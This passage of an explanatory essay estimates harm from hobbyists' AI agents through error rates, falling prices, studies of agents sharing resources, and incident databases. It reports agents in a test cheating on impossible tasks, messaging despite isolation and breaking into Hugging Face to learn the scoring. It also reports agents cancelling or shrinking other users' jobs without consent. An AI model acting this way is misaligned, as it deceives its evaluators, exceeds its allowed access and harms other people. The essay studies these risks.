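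Stronger models reach hobbyists quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Data Insights* that open models, which anyone can download, are six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The largest open models need far more memory than a gaming computer has, but people can rent suitable machines. When someone runs an open model on their own, no vendor watches for dangerous behaviour.

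It is less clear whether stronger models cause harmful side effects more often or less often per task. Such models may understand requests better, but people give more work and wider access to a model they trust. If a new model halved p to one in 200,000 and its users gave it ten times as many tasks, the million agents would cause 15,000 harmful side effects a year instead of 3,000.

### Falling prices

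*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives the average as a fall of about 47% every quarter. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than the average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a smaller fall of five- to tenfold a year.

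Suppose a user's agent does 300 tasks a year at 40 cents each in model fees, for a total of $120. After a 13-fold fall in fees, a task costs about 3 cents, and the same $120 buys 3,900 tasks. If all users kept spending the same amount and nothing else changed, the million agents would cause 39,000 harmful side effects a year.

That is probably too pessimistic, because few people have 3,900 errands a year, and many would rather pay for a better model than for more tasks. In October, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity now under construction could support more AI agents than the US has workers, and asked whether there would be enough work for them.

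Lower prices also weaken the spending caps that protect hobbyists from runaway agents. At 40 cents a task, a $10 prepaid balance stops an agent after 25 tasks. A year later, the same $10 would let it do 325. A limit on the number of actions doesn't weaken as prices fall. Cheaper models could also make agents safer, since it would cost very little to have a second model check each message before the agent sends it.

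### Many agents and one shared resource

The formula assumes that agents don't affect one another. But if every member of a gym has an agent, the agents compete for the same places. Four agents form 6 pairs that could get in each other's way, and 16 agents form 120. The rate of harmful side effects can therefore rise with the number of agents, even if no model or instruction gets worse.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group of users with a team that had one agent per user. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs for each scenario and arrangement. Each request was within the models' abilities, but together the users wanted more than a shared resource could provide.

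In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget for jobs that ran overnight. In one scenario, four researchers needed 288 million tokens of output but had a budget of 100 million. In another set, programmers had to get corrections into a shared project before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to reschedule a routine patient.

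| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for code corrections | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. The separate agents could message each other in all these runs. Without messages, the teams sharing the computing budget reached only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

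Larger teams did less work. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents in teams of four used the computing budget, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had a higher total score, so a good group result can hide that some users lost their work.

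The fourth set of scenarios most closely resembles how people use consumer agents. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 users shared a food order or a booking, and one of them had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. In nearly all the team runs, somebody had sent the request to the agent that completed the order, but that agent could see it only 47% to 67% of the time. It often placed the order before the message arrived.

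Paliskara and colleagues then changed the ordering software so that an agent couldn't complete an order until it had read its messages. With this change, 73% of the Opus 5 teams' failed cases succeeded when rerun, compared with 46% without it. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above that of the single agent. The operators of shared services could therefore prevent many of these failures themselves, much as the gym could have checked who owned a booking.

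The comparison is a little unfair to personal agents, because strangers who want the same restaurant table don't normally share one agent. The study also didn't test people doing these tasks for themselves, so the results can't show whether agents share worse than their owners would. They do show that a group can end up badly off even when every user has made a reasonable request.

Agents that use the same model also tend to make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs between them. Groups using OpenAI's Sol completed 6 on average, and groups using Google's Gemini about 5. When each agent's prompt contained a different number, both averages rose to 7.25. Giving all nine agents the same number made the Sol groups do worse, so the improvement came from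 the differences between the prompts. Haiku agents didn't benefit because they chose the same option in every condition. Personal agents with the same default instructions could likewise all try to book the same slot and leave others empty.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit known weaknesses in software. It loosened the safeguards that normally block such behaviour and launched tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two employees of the non-profit evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, describes how about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the company that develops TRL and LeRobot.

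An ordinary mistake had made some of the test's tasks impossible, and it was mostly the agents given these tasks that started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce passing answers. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they got by cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

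A hobbyist could easily include an impossible task in a home-made test. The consequences were much larger in the Hugging Face incident because the models were strong and many of them could work together. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. Security specialist Joshua Saxe said that researchers had run tests like this for years, but in his view models had now become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*).

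The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said in July that the intruder had accessed several credentials and some internal datasets, but that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models. If the agents had altered those models, an accident at one laboratory could have affected thousands of hobbyists who downloaded them.

A laboratory with a few very capable systems can cause a single large event. Most amateurs' agents are too weak and too separate to do that, and are more likely to cause many small events in different places. The two kinds of harm also leave very different evidence. METR and Redwood could study more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Their picture is incomplete because they relied heavily on unreliable AI agents to read this material and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. Still, nobody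 has comparable evidence for the attack on Shambaugh.

### What incident databases leave out

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers examine the most serious cases. METR had already documented dozens of incidents at the major AI companies. Amateurs have no system for logging and reviewing incidents, so most of what the public knows about their accidents comes from social media and the news.

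Incident databases have the same gaps as those reports and can add mistakes. The OECD's entry on the gym booking, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation*, has a summary and an explanation written by an AI. The explanation classifies the event as misuse, which Bird's account contradicts, and the summary presents the cancellation as fact, although it is still uncertain. The entry lists the industries and types of harm involved, but not who set up the agent, which permissions were on or whether anyone had reviewed the setup. A researcher therefore couldn't use entries like this to compare amateurs with professionals.

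A database also can't show how common such accidents are. Suppose it gains three amateur cases in a year. If people report one harmful side effect in a thousand, the true number is about 3,000, but if they report one in ten, it is about 30. A rise from three cases to six could mean that agents had become more dangerous, that more people were using them, or that more journalists were interested. The entries are still evidence that a particular failure can happen.

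A better estimate would need a count of tasks as well as accidents. Researchers could recruit volunteers and check their agents' logs, but they would need many volunteers. At the hypothetical error rate of one in 100,000, a thousand users each doing 300 tasks a year would produce only about three harmful side effects. Toolmakers could collect this information more easily, and some hobbyists already share data about what they run through Home Assistant's voluntary statistics.

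### The case that the harm stays small

So far there is no sign of a large increase in harm to the public. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is useful evidence against a sudden wave of attacks, but it can't rule out scattered harm. Even if all 3,000 victims in the invented example lived in the United States, they would be about one adult in 90,000, too few to affect a poll. Many of them also wouldn't call a lost gym booking a cyber incident.

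The number of amateur agents may also grow more slowly than it did in early 2026. Xiong and Zhang found that people created the most new skills in March, and that by May the rate had fallen to a fraction of that level. Changes to OpenClaw's main code fell by more than half between May and June. If vendors keep improving their models, a correction can reach everybody's agents as quickly as a fault can.

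Most errands involve small sums and mistakes that people can put right, which is perhaps the best reason to expect little harm, but a few very expensive mistakes could still make the total large. At $50 each, 3,000 harmful side effects would cost $150,000, less than many companies spend on one engineer. If just three of them cost $1 million each, they would add about $3 million to the total, 20 times the cost of all the others. An agent isn't limited by its size as a Lego robot is, and the worst it can do depends largely on which accounts its owner has connected.
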